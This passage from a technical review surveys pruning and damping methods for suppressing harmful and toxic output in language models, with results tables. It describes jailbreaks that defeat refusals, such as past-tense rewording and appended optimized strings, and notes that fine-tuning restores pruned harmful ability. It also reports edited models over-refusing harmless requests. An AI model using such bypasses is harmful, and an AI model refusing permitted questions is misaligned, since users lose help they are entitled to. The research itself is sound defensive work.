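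General performance declined modestly. Llama's trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64%, its average on a group of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%, and its perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1. The 14B Qwen model lost about the same amount.

Two controls support the selection. Zeroing random weights, matched to the selected ones in number, location and size, changed neither harmfulness nor general performance. Zeroing the weights ranked just below the cutoff reduced harmfulness, but less than zeroing the top ones, especially in the Qwen models and under stronger bypass attempts. So the top-ranked weights matter more, but weights below the cutoff also contribute to harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues also tried pruning only the selected weights in the first half of the layers, or only those in the second half. Neither matched the full effect in any of the three models, so the weights behind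 harmful answers are not confined to a few layers.

Many of the pruned models' responses were refusals, but others were endless repetition or broken sentences. The classifier scores these incoherent responses as harmless, which is fair if the aim is to measure danger, but it means that part of the measured drop in harmfulness is a loss of coherence on harmful topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of the 14B Qwen model's responses to harmful requests fell from 0.96 to 0.75.

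The most surprising result is that pruning weights selected on one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in all the others. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights using a single category, such as malware, after removing any example that overlapped with the category they would test, such as hate speech. The selected weights also overlapped more between two harm categories than between a harm category and trivia questions. A developer may therefore not need examples of every harm to suppress many of them, but the shared weights also make it difficult to remove one kind of content without affecting related kinds.

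### Alignment training and narrow fine-tuning

Pruning worked better on models that had gone through alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. When trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 5 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by 48% in the version without that training. The pretrained Qwen models were an exception, with reductions of over 93%. They already refused many requests, so their training data probably contained examples of refusal.

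The developers of OLMo-3-7B published checkpoints from successive stages of training, so the stages can be compared. In the hardest test, with a 10-point limit on lost accuracy, the reduction was 39% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. It was 94% after direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favor better answers over worse ones, and 96% after reinforcement learning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that early alignment training mostly adds refusal, while later training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer weights. The stages differ in more than their method, so showing that preference training is the cause would require a controlled experiment. Model size also matters. Orgad and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 and could not separate harmful generation from general ability in the smallest, which has 1.5 billion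 parameters.

If many kinds of harmful behavior depend on the same weights, training a model on one kind could strengthen the others. That would explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To test this, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used those answers to select weights, pruned those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned the pruned model on the bad advice.

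Pruning beforehand substantially reduced misaligned answers outside the training topic, but the models still learned the bad advice itself and gave it as readily as unpruned models did. In most cases, pruning weights selected with one kind of bad advice worked about as well against another kind, while pruning random weights had no effect. Pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests helped only occasionally, so emergent misalignment seems to be a partly separate problem. Performance usually dropped only slightly, but the 14B Qwen model became significantly worse at programming after pruning based on dangerous advice about extreme sports.

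*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, keeps the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest. On some datasets, keeping less than 0.1% of the changes preserved the narrow behavior and removed nearly all of its side effects. On others, including medical advice with a 14B Qwen model, the behavior and the side effects appeared together as the method kept more changes.

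### Side effects and limits

The clearest side effect is over-refusal. The 14B Qwen model declined 1% of requests to explain why something was harmful before pruning and 99% afterwards. For Llama the figure rose from 50% to 100%. Tests that got around the refusals showed that the ability to explain was still largely there, but an ordinary user would not have seen it. Llama also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the share of harmless requests it labeled harmful rose from 2% to 32%.

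Over-refusal extended to harmless questions on nearby topics. Orgad and colleagues wrote ordinary requests for financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some questions, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all the questions, but the 14B model now began 73% of its responses with an apology, and the 32B model 46%. Scores on standard benchmarks, which contain few such questions, barely changed.

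B-TAP can protect only the behaviors that its benign examples contain. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, encountered this limit when they used it against sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their version first excludes the protected weights, then fills a fixed quota of 1,000 from the rest. (With a quota of two in the example above, it would prune A and C.) Zeroing the 1,000 weights made the models less likely to give in to a user's mistaken belief, even on new questions and phrasings, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

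The pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and software tools, even when the corrections were right. The benign examples had included no such corrections. To check for a common mechanism, Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh samples reproduced 70% to 85% of the weights, so the overlap is partial but large. Adding examples of justified correction to the protected set might help, but if the two behaviors depend on the same weights, protecting one will preserve some of the other.

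Some abilities can't be pruned cleanly. When Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to target factual knowledge, using trivia questions, the models lost facts and the ability to write harmful answers at about the same rate. Factual knowledge probably depends on weights that serve many purposes, so a developer can't assume that B-TAP will erase particular dangerous knowledge just because it succeeded with harmful answers.

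Pruning also left the underlying knowledge in place, and fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples restored much of the pruned models' ability to produce harmful answers. The classifier scored many of the recovered answers only slightly below those of unpruned models given the same training. A second judge, which rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions, found a larger difference. The unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10, while more of the pruned models' answers had the right format but little usable content. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions, which often weakens refusal by accident, did less to undo the edit. Afterwards, harmfulness was 88% lower in the pruned Llama than in the unpruned one, but only 32% lower in the 32B Qwen model. Orgad and colleagues present B-TAP as a way to study how models produce harmful content, not as a safeguard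 ready for use.

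## Damping neurons by a fixed or graded amount

Pruning sets g = 0 for every selected component, whether it ranks first or barely makes the cutoff. Damping allows values between 0 and 1, and g can be the same for the whole selection or vary with each component's score. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of these options for neurons. It tests zeroing, constant damping and graded damping on neurons associated with toxic language, in seven models released between 2019 and 2023. Earlier work from the same group had made models write about a concept by holding the neurons associated with it at high values. That work also noted, without giving measurements, that zeroing these neurons did not remove the concept.

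### Scoring neurons by AUROC

All three treatments start from the same kind of neuron ranking. Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments through each model and recorded each neuron's highest value across the tokens in each comment. They scored each neuron by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment produces a higher value than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A neuron unrelated to toxicity scores about 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1.

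Suppose a neuron peaks at 4 and 6 on two toxic comments, and at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5 on five non-toxic ones. Pairing each toxic comment with each non-toxic one gives ten pairs. The 6 is higher than all five non-toxic values, and the 4 is higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.80. The real data gave a million pairs per neuron.

AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a neuron with tiny activations can score as high as one with large activations, although damping it would change the model's output much less. Like a linear probe, AUROC also measures only correlation, so a high-scoring neuron may detect toxic text without contributing to its generation. Suau and colleagues checked for this by damping random neurons, which raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged.

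Their search covered the outputs of every matrix in the neuron blocks, so their "neurons" include each entry of the vector that a block adds to the residual stream, as well as neurons in the usual sense. MPT-7B has about 655,000 of these units.

### Three treatments

Zeroing sets g to 0 for the k neurons with the highest scores. Constant damping multiplies those k neurons by one factor, such as 0.5. The graded method, AUROC adaptation (AURA), changes every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and sets

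g = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

An AUROC of 0.80 gives g = 0.4. The smallest factors in the study were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, for AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.85, so AURA never silenced a neuron completely. AURA also has nothing to tune, while zeroing requires choosing k, and constant damping requires choosing both k and g. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by g makes the change permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

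To measure toxicity, Suau and colleagues gave each model 5,000 sentence openings from the RealToxicityPrompts collection and generated 25 short continuations of each. The toxicity score is the proportion of openings for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic.

On MPT-7B, zeroing a small number of neurons reduced toxicity slightly. Beyond about 2,000 neurons, both perplexity and toxicity rose. Halving the neurons' outputs preserved perplexity up to about 4,000 neurons and reduced toxicity further. The table shows the best result for each treatment, and the results of zeroing and constant damping on the same neurons as AURA.

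| Treatment of MPT-7B | Neurons changed | Toxicity divided by | Perplexity (originally 5.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | best k | 1.1 | 6.04 |
| Constant damping | best k, best g | 2.3 | 6.90 |
| AURA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.32 |
| Zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | above 1,000 |
| Constant damping | all with AUROC above 0.5, best g | not reported | above 1,000 |

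In the last row, constant damping of the same neurons ruined the model, so softness alone does not explain AURA's success. Most neurons that score just above 0.5 have little to do with toxicity. With 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments, an unrelated neuron will typically score within about 0.015 of 0.5 by chance. AURA gives such a neuron a factor of at least 0.97, while constant damping weakens it as much as it weakens the best toxicity detector in the model.

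The limits of 2,000 zeroed neurons and 4,000 halved neurons amount to the same total reduction if multiplying a neuron's activation by g counts as removing 1 − g of it. MPT-7B may tolerate a certain total reduction, which damping spreads over more neurons. Both limits are approximate and come from one model, so the match could be a coincidence. But spreading the reduction did help against toxicity, since tuned damping more than halved it and tuned zeroing barely lowered it.

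### Results on seven models

The main comparison across models is between zeroing and AURA. For zeroing, Suau and colleagues chose the k that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2 points. Each cell below lists the values for the original model, zeroing and AURA, in that order. Trivia accuracy is the percentage of answers that exactly match the expected one.

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Trivia accuracy |
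|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 / 0.348 / 0.289 | 29.07 / 28.90 / 28.11 | 6.0 / 6.3 / 4.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 0.346 / 0.180 | 9.00 / 8.99 / 9.52 | 38.2 / 37.9 / 22.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 / 0.389 / 0.243 | 7.39 / 7.38 / 7.63 | 52.7 / 52.0 / 47.9 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 0.290 / 0.187 | 5.98 / 6.04 / 6.32 | 27.5 / 28.2 / 18.1 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 / 0.341 / 0.240 | 5.72 / 5.78 / 5.98 | 52.8 / 51.2 / 47.2 |
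| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 0.131 / 0.218 | 5.98 / 7.92 / 7.96 | 49.0 / 31.8 / 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 0.103 / 0.173 | 6.24 / 6.78 / 6.96 | 59.3 / 52.8 / 56.7 |

AURA reduced toxicity more than zeroing did in the first five models, often by a wide margin. In Falcon-7B, AURA cut the score by more than half, while zeroing cut it by about a tenth. In Llama 2 and Mistral, zeroing reduced toxicity clearly more than AURA, with slightly lower perplexity. In a separate search over constant factors g, the best value for Mistral was 0, although 0.5 was a reasonable compromise in every model.

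In all seven models, the treatment that reduced toxicity more also left the model with the worse trivia score. Falcon-7B lost 15.5 points with AURA, and Llama 2 lost 17.2 with zeroing. Part of Falcon-7B's loss came from exact-match scoring, because the edited model tended to answer in full sentences, which were marked wrong. Counting an answer as correct if it contained the original model's answer reduced the loss to about 9 points. Suau and colleagues did not publish a similar correction for zeroing.

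People also compared continuations written with and without AURA. They judged the AURA version less toxic in 35% of comparisons and more toxic in 14%. These judgments are a useful check because the toxicity classifier was trained on the same family of comments used to score the neurons. The judges also found the AURA version less coherent in 32% of comparisons and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, the coherence figures were 50% and 7%, much worse than expected from its small loss in trivia accuracy. The judges saw no text from models with zeroed neurons.

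AURA remained effective against most instructions to be offensive. When Falcon-7B-instruct was instructed not to say anything nice, its toxicity rose from 0.385 to 0.684, and AURA reduced it to 0.272. AURA had much less effect when the model was instructed to imitate a combative, unethical and foolish person, reducing toxicity from 0.767 to 0.697. Suau and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia comments did not capture those traits, so the method had not found the relevant neurons.

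### What differs besides softness

The most obvious difference between zeroing and AURA is the number of neurons they change. Zeroing changed at most a limited set of top-ranked neurons, while AURA changed every neuron above 0.5, most of them only slightly. For Falcon-7B, zeroing more neurons seems unlikely to have worked better. The search could have used a larger k as long as perplexity rose by no more than 2 points, but its best result left perplexity almost unchanged. Zeroing more neurons must have either stopped reducing toxicity or pushed perplexity past the limit.

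The MPT-7B experiment is therefore the cleanest test of softness, because zeroing and halving used the same ranking and the same values of k. Its results favor halving. The results for Llama 2 and Mistral are evidence against any general rule, and Suau and colleagues suggest that the SiLU design of these models, which has two numbers per neuron, may be the cause.

This design also changes what a damping factor does. The search scored the two numbers separately, so the method could damp one or both, and it damped them before SiLU. For a neuron with a SiLU input of 2, halving both numbers leaves about 21% of the output, so a factor of 0.5 affects some neurons more than others, even within one model. This is a reason not to treat the same g as the same strength across architectures, though it doesn't explain why zeroing worked better in these two models.

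The main comparison also did not hold toxicity suppression equal. On Llama 2, the two methods had nearly equal perplexity, at 7.92 for zeroing and 7.96 for AURA. Zeroing left less toxicity but reduced trivia accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 2.6 for AURA. The published numbers don't show whether a weaker version of zeroing that left toxicity at AURA's level would have lost much less accuracy.

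### Later tests of neuron damping

AURA has since become a standard baseline, and it also works on newer models. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) reports that it lowered the rate of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 2.12% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.90% in Llama 3 8B. Scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, changed by at most 0.2 points. The paper also tested four methods that shift activations instead of only shrinking them. Three reduced toxicity more than AURA, and the fourth, ActAdd, reduced it much less. The paper's own method, Linear-AcT, reached 0.56% and 1.35% but lowered MMLU scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points. The comparison didn't include zeroing, so it doesn't show whether zeroing would also outperform AURA on Llama 3, which has the same gated design as Llama 2.

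In the same paper, Suau and colleagues tested AURA on truthfulness, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test barely changed in either model (from 21.05% to 21.20%, and from 25.46% to 25.34%). They had expected the method to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent. Truthfulness may be harder because avoiding a false answer requires producing a true one, and damping neurons adds no information.

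*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied AURA's formula to models that take both images and text. It damped only neurons whose AUROC exceeded a chosen threshold, which spares the many neurons near 0.5 but makes the damping change abruptly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a neuron at 0.71 gets g = 0.58, while one at 0.69 stays at 1. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 45.0% to 4.5%, without a general increase in refusals. The result supports damping as a defense, but the main baselines were an activation-steering method and a prompt-based one, so it doesn't show how damping compares with removal.

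Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues question the neuron score in *Redefining Experts* (2025). In four models tested on English comments, single neurons had an average AUROC of about 0.55, compared with 0.63 for classifiers that used a whole layer. AURA would multiply the output of a neuron at 0.55 by 0.9. A few neurons could still be much stronger than the average, and Suau and colleagues found some at 0.85 or higher. The more serious objection is that the ranking mixes neurons that recognize toxicity with neurons that produce it, so damping may also weaken the model's ability to recognize toxic text.

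Shaik and colleagues apply soft reweighting to directions in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, rather than to neurons. They decompose the matrix into independent directions, find those most active just before toxic tokens, and multiply the strength of each by a constant below 1. They report a 58% reduction in toxicity with a rise of 3.62 points in perplexity, which exceeds the 2-point limit that Suau and colleagues set for zeroing. On a combined score for toxicity and perplexity, their method beat zeroing, constant damping and AURA in every model except MPT-7B, where it roughly tied with AURA.

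Evidence from training also suggests that toxicity depends on more than a small set of neurons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can make a model less toxic, and an earlier explanation was that it mainly damps toxic neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tests this by taking a model without safety training and setting its toxic neurons to the values they have after DPO. Depending on the model, this reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The experiment damped the neurons only as much as DPO does, so stronger damping of the same neurons might reduce toxicity further.

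Damping does less to reduce invented facts. *H-Neurons* (2025) introduced a test that multiplies selected neurons by a constant between 0 and 3 and measures how readily the model complies when it shouldn't. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) applied the same kind of scaling to factual questions in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even zeroing the neurons changed the rate of invented answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The paper concludes that these neurons, fewer than 0.1% of the total, indicate hallucination without controlling it. Amplifying such neurons doesn't help either. Cavus and colleagues found that zeroing them in Gemma 3 4B lowered trivia accuracy. Doubling them also lowered it slightly, from 49.6% to 49.0%.

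Some recent methods do not derive g from a detection score. *NeuronTune* (2025) learns the values of g by training on safety and usefulness data together, and adjusts both neurons that support safety and neurons that support usefulness. A developer can favor either goal by changing how many neurons of each kind the method modifies.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Graded damping can also apply to single weights. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduces a method, SSD, that makes image classifiers forget part of their training data, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their photographs. SSD shrinks weights that matter much more for the data to be forgotten than for the training data as a whole.

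The importance of a weight w on a dataset is the average squared gradient of the loss L:

F(w) = average of (∂L/∂w)²

Squaring discards the sign, so unlike B-TAP, SSD does not distinguish weights that support the unwanted output from weights that oppose it. Let F_f be the importance on the forget data and F_D the importance on all the training data. The company can compute F_D once, store it and delete the data. SSD then changes a weight only if

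F_f > α·F_D

and multiplies it by

g = min(λ·F_D/F_f, 1)

where α controls how selective the method is and λ how gentle.

Foster and colleagues derived the rule from pruning in two steps. Zeroing every weight with any importance for the forget data would ruin the model, because nearly all weights have some. They therefore added the threshold α, as in other pruning methods that compare forget and retain data. But zeroing treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it, so they instead multiplied each weight above the threshold by a factor that shrinks as the ratio F_f/F_D grows.

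Here is the calculation for three invented weights, using α = 10 and λ = 1, the settings for most of the experiments on the ResNet18 network.

| Weight | Value | F_D | F_f | F_f/F_D | g | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.125 | 12.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.002 | 0.100 | 50 | 0.02 | −0.012 |

A stays below the threshold and keeps its full value, while B is only slightly above it and loses 92% of its value. The two formulas imply that whenever F_f/F_D is greater than α, g must be less than λ/α, which is 0.1 here, so no weight can end up at half strength. In the experiments on faces, with α = 50 and λ = 0.1, every selected weight shrank to less than 0.2% of its value. At these settings, the effect of SSD is close to pruning, even though it is by definition a soft method.

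SSD worked well on images. Foster and colleagues used it to remove the class "rocket" from a ResNet18 trained on 100 classes, which changed 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A model retrained from scratch without rockets reached 72.8% on those classes. A privacy attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data identified 93.4% of the rocket images before the edit and 2.2% afterwards, close to the 1.0% for the retrained model. SSD took two minutes, compared with half an hour for retraining.

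Matching a retrained model is a better goal than reaching zero accuracy on the forgotten images, because a model may still recognize what an image shows without having seen it before. SSD did less well by this standard when the forgotten images resembled retained ones. ResNet18 classified 91.5% of sea images correctly after retraining without them, but only 75.4% after SSD. SSD also doesn't guarantee forgetting, and Foster and colleagues expect repeated use to degrade the model eventually. They compared SSD with retraining and other unlearning methods, but not with their own pruning rule, so the results don't show whether keeping a small part of each weight helps.

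In *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024) made the method easier to apply by replacing the loss with the size of the model's output, so the forget data no longer needs labels. They found the results competitive on image models. SSD gives the same result every time on a given model, so repeating a run doesn't show how it would perform on another model trained in the same way. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues for testing unlearning methods on models from several training runs.

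*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) applies SSD to language models, as a baseline for removing hazardous knowledge, and computes importance from the log-perplexity of text. In a search over λ from 0.00001 to 1, the best settings were λ = 0.001 with α = 0.5 for biology, and λ = 0.01 with α = 1 for cybersecurity. Under Foster and colleagues' formula, these leave less than 0.2% and 1% of each selected weight, respectively, which is close to removal even though the search range allowed much gentler damping.

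## Rescaling attention heads compared with removing them

Removing attention heads helped in two experiments, but their results seem to conflict on whether partial scaling works. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) trained scaling factors for a few heads that help harmful requests get past refusal. This reduced attack success more than zeroing the same heads did in all four models they tested. In the head experiment from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* mentioned earlier, only removal had a clear effect.

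### How ASGuard trains its factors

Models that refuse a harmful request often answer it when an attacker rewords it in the past tense, perhaps because it then resembles a question about history. ASGuard repairs this known weakness. Park and colleagues reworded each of 100 harmful requests 20 times. They separated the requests for which rewording worked from those the model still refused, and used a form of attribution patching to trace the connections behind the responses in each group. They then kept the heads that appeared only in the successful attacks. This left 11 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 heads in Qwen2.5-7B, 9 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in OLMo-2-7B.

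The scaling stage gives each of these heads a vector s, with one factor for every entry (or channel) of the head's z vector:

z' = s ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Llama's heads have 128 channels each, so 11 heads need 1,408 factors. The model's own weights θ stay frozen while training minimizes

L(s) = −average of log P(refusal | harmful prompt; θ, s)

A scaling factor can take any value, including values above 1 or below 0. Multiplying the matching columns of the head's output matrix by the same factors makes the change permanent without adding computation when the model runs.

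The fine-tuning stage reverses what is fixed and what can change. It holds the factors at their trained values s* and updates the model's weights:

L(θ) = −average of log P(refusal | prompt; θ, s*)

Park and colleagues then detach the factors, so the final model contains no scaling. They call this preventative fine-tuning. They reason that because the vulnerable heads are impaired during training, the model has to learn to refuse by other routes, and those routes remain once the heads work normally again. For this stage they use a deliberately exaggerated s*, which in Llama comes from seven passes over the data instead of three.

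Neither formula has a term for harmless prompts. Nothing in the loss itself discourages a model from refusing too much.

### Attack success and its price

Each cell in this table lists results for the original model, head removal, scaling only and the full method, in that order. The over-refusal figures come from borderline harmless prompts.

| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | MMLU |
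|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 / 29 / 13 / 8 | 28.9 / 34.7 / 66.2 / 66.8 | 68.2 / 65.2 / 64.3 / 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 / 41 / 37 / 8 | 12.9 / 14.6 / 42.6 / 70.5 | 74.2 / 74.0 / 73.1 / 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 / 34 / 26 / 19 | 70.5 / 73.6 / 72.4 / 88.0 | 72.2 / 71.5 / 50.3 / 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 / 22 / 17 / 9 | 43.5 / 45.1 / 48.8 / 69.2 | 60.5 / 60.1 / 59.5 / 60.6 |

Scaling suppressed the attack more than removal did in every model, but it did not cause less collateral damage. In Qwen, attack success was only four points lower with scaling than with removal, while over-refusal was 28 points higher. In Llama, over-refusal rose from 28.9% to 66.2%. Gemma lost 21.9 points on MMLU, and its refusal of openly toxic requests fell from 96.7% to 91.9%, so scaling weakened its general safety even as it suppressed the attack. Gemma's scaling factors were trained for five passes at a higher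 learning rate than the other models' factors, which may have contributed.

Fine-tuning restored the models' knowledge, bringing MMLU scores back to within 0.2 points of the original in all four models, and lowered attack success further. But it also raised over-refusal above the level for scaling alone in every model, by less than a point in Llama and by 28 points in Qwen.

These side effects look milder than those of ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning OLMo on a mixture with 30% refusals brought attack success to 8% and over-refusal to 91.8%, compared with 9% and 69.2% for ASGuard. Park and colleagues also combine their measures into an overall score, but it is a poor guide to usefulness. On Qwen, ASGuard scores 58.8 and ordinary fine-tuning scores 58.7, even though the fine-tuned model refuses 98.5% of borderline harmless prompts.

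The search, the training and the main test all used prompts from the same set of 100 requests, so the attack success rates may be lower than they would be on new requests. The Llama model repaired against past-tense rewording also became more resistant to two unrelated attacks. Success fell from 15% to 1% for attacks that append an optimized string of text, and from 30% to 15% for attacks that restate the request in formal logic. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model now refuses more requests of all kinds.

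### How much of the effect comes from training

Removal has nothing to tune once the heads are chosen, whereas ASGuard adjusts more than a thousand numbers to make refusals likely. The comparison therefore mixes softness with optimization. Park and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate them, in which they trained factors for ten random Llama heads that had appeared in none of the traced circuits. Together with their removal tests, this gives attack success for four combinations (the original model is at 42%):

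| | Random heads | Identified heads |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | about 40% to 41% | 29% |
| Trained scaling | 25% | 13% |

Targeting the identified heads instead of random ones lowers attack success by about 12 points, whether the heads are scaled or removed. Scaling heads with trained factors instead of removing them lowers it by about 16 points for either set. Trained scaling of random heads worked slightly better than removing the identified ones. This result comes from only one random set in one model, but it shows that much of ASGuard's advantage over removal has little to do with preserving what is useful in the vulnerable heads.

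Trained factors change the z vector by (s − 1) ⊙ (m + d), where m is again the average and d is the part that varies with the input. The term (s − 1) ⊙ m is the same for every prompt, so training may partly be finding a constant push toward refusal. Almost any head with a sizeable average output could supply such a push. This would explain why random heads work and why over-refusal rises (to 43.3% with the random heads). Park and colleagues did not test this directly, for instance by replacing the scaling with a fixed added vector.

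Scaling the random heads also comes closest to matching the suppression from removing the identified heads, with attack success at 25% and 29% respectively. Scaling gave a higher MMLU score (67.4 against 65.2) but also more over-refusal (43.3% against 34.7%), so neither treatment clearly has milder side effects.

After fine-tuning, the choice of heads mostly affects side effects. With random heads, the full procedure reduced attack success to 5%, compared with 8% for the identified heads, but over-refusal rose to 89.0%. One possible reason is that factors on the identified heads already produce many refusals during training, leaving less for the weights to learn, while factors on random heads have a weaker effect, so the weights have to move further toward refusal. A run with the same fine-tuning data but no scaling would show how much the temporary factors contribute, but the study doesn't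 include one.

The repaired Llama seems to use different heads. When Park and colleagues traced its circuits again, ten of the eleven heads no longer appeared. The heads still carried information about tense, however. A linear probe on one of the strongest tense detectors classified 73.4% of prompts correctly, slightly more than the 71.9% before the repair.

### Fixed factors on heads chosen by removal

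*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* examined whether jailbreaks work because the text an attacker wraps around a request draws the model's attention away from the request. The wrapping did redirect attention, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused, so the shift did not explain compliance. This led to an experiment testing whether changing individual attention heads would change whether the model complied.

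The study first screened heads with simple activity measures, such as the change in the size of a head's output. It then ablated the candidates on training prompts and selected those whose removal had the largest effect. On held-out attacks, the unedited model complied 74% of the time. Removing the selected heads lowered this rate substantially and left behavior on benign instructions near its original level. Rescaling the heads by fixed factors (0.5, 1.5 and 2.0) had no such consistent effect.

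If the total effect were proportional to the change in a head's output, halving the heads' outputs would have reduced compliance half as much as removing the heads did, and amplifying them would have raised it. The results did not fit this pattern, which is evidence against treating removal as just a stronger version of damping. Redundant heads, as in the earlier two-head example, or self-repair could explain the mismatch.

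However, the experiment is a narrow test of soft reweighting. Only one of its three factors weakens a head, so it does not measure the effect of g = 0.2 or g = 0.1. The selection also favors removal, since heads made the final list only if ablating them had an effect. Every selected head received the same factor, whereas ASGuard could weaken one channel and strengthen another.

### Can a single factor redirect a head?

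ASGuard's use of a separate factor for each channel may explain the conflict. A vector of factors can change the direction of a head's output, while a single factor can only change its length. The head from the first worked example has z = (2, 1) and an output matrix W with rows (1, 0), (2, −1) and (0, 3), so its output is (2, 3, 3). Suppose the first number of the output promotes compliance and the third promotes refusal.

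| Change to z | New z | Written vector |
|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | (2, 3, 3) |
| one factor, 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1.5, 1.5) |
| one factor, 2 | (4, 2) | (4, 6, 6) |
| factors (0.25, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −1, 6) |

A single factor keeps the push toward refusal at 1.5 times the push toward compliance. The channel factors cut the push toward compliance to a quarter and double the push toward refusal. In effect, ASGuard reweights attention neurons, the units that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned, and which worked better as units to remove than whole heads.

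If this freedom were essential, a method with one factor per head should fail even after training. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, built such a method. It computes a factor for each selected head at each token position of the prompt:

g = exp[λ·φ(q·w/√d + b)]

Here q is the head's query (the vector it uses to decide where to attend), rescaled to a standard size, and d is the query's length. Training sets w and b. The function φ is nonlinear, and λ controls how far g can move from 1. With λ = 1, a φ of −0.7 gives g ≈ 0.5 and a φ of 0.7 gives g ≈ 2. The exponential is always positive, so the method cannot completely remove a head or reverse its output. The method does not rescale heads at the positions where the model writes its answer, but the altered prompt representations still influence that answer.

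Training also chooses the heads. Each head has a score, and random noise added to the scores lets the method try different sets of heads. The final version keeps the 20% of heads with the highest scores. The training data contains as many harmless prompts as harmful ones, a balance that ASGuard's loss lacks.

The single factors worked well after training on only 30 prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts rejected across nine kinds of attack before each slash and the over-refusal rate after it.

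| Model | Original | AttentionSwitch | ASGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 87.5 / 7.6 | 99.6 / 13.2 | 90.0 / 9.6 |
| DeepSeek | 61.7 / 18.0 | 92.1 / 17.6 | 62.1 / 18.0 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2 / 4.0 | 91.6 / 4.4 | 75.1 / 14.8 |

MMLU scores for AttentionSwitch stayed within about half a point of the original in these three models. The two methods differ in too many ways for this table to show whether redirecting heads helps, but Obidov and colleagues also tried per-channel factors in their method. Averaged over five models, the models rejected 96.6% of attacks with the single factor and 96.2% with per-channel factors. Over-refusal was 10.1% with the single factor and 12.7% with per-channel factors, and the models answered 97.7% and 95.9% of ordinary harmless prompts, respectively. Redirecting each head separately was therefore unnecessary and may have made over-refusal slightly worse.

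Geometry gives another reason to doubt the explanation. Multiplying a head's output by a single factor can't change that output's direction, but it can change the direction of the sum of several heads' outputs. If head A writes (2, 0) and head B writes (0, 2), their sum is (2, 2). Halving A alone gives (1, 2), which points in a new direction. AttentionSwitch adjusts about a fifth of all heads, so it can redirect the stream in many ways. ASGuard changes only 7 to 11 heads, so channel factors may matter more there. Training one factor for each of ASGuard's heads, with the same data and loss, would test this.

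Training better explains the conflict. Trained factors worked whether each head had one or many, and even when the heads were chosen at random. The factors that failed were fixed in advance and identical for every selected head. The strength of the rescaling may also need to vary between components, as it did in AURA. In AttentionSwitch it also varies with the prompt, so that method's success doesn't show that one constant per head would be enough.

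### Amplifying heads that support refusal

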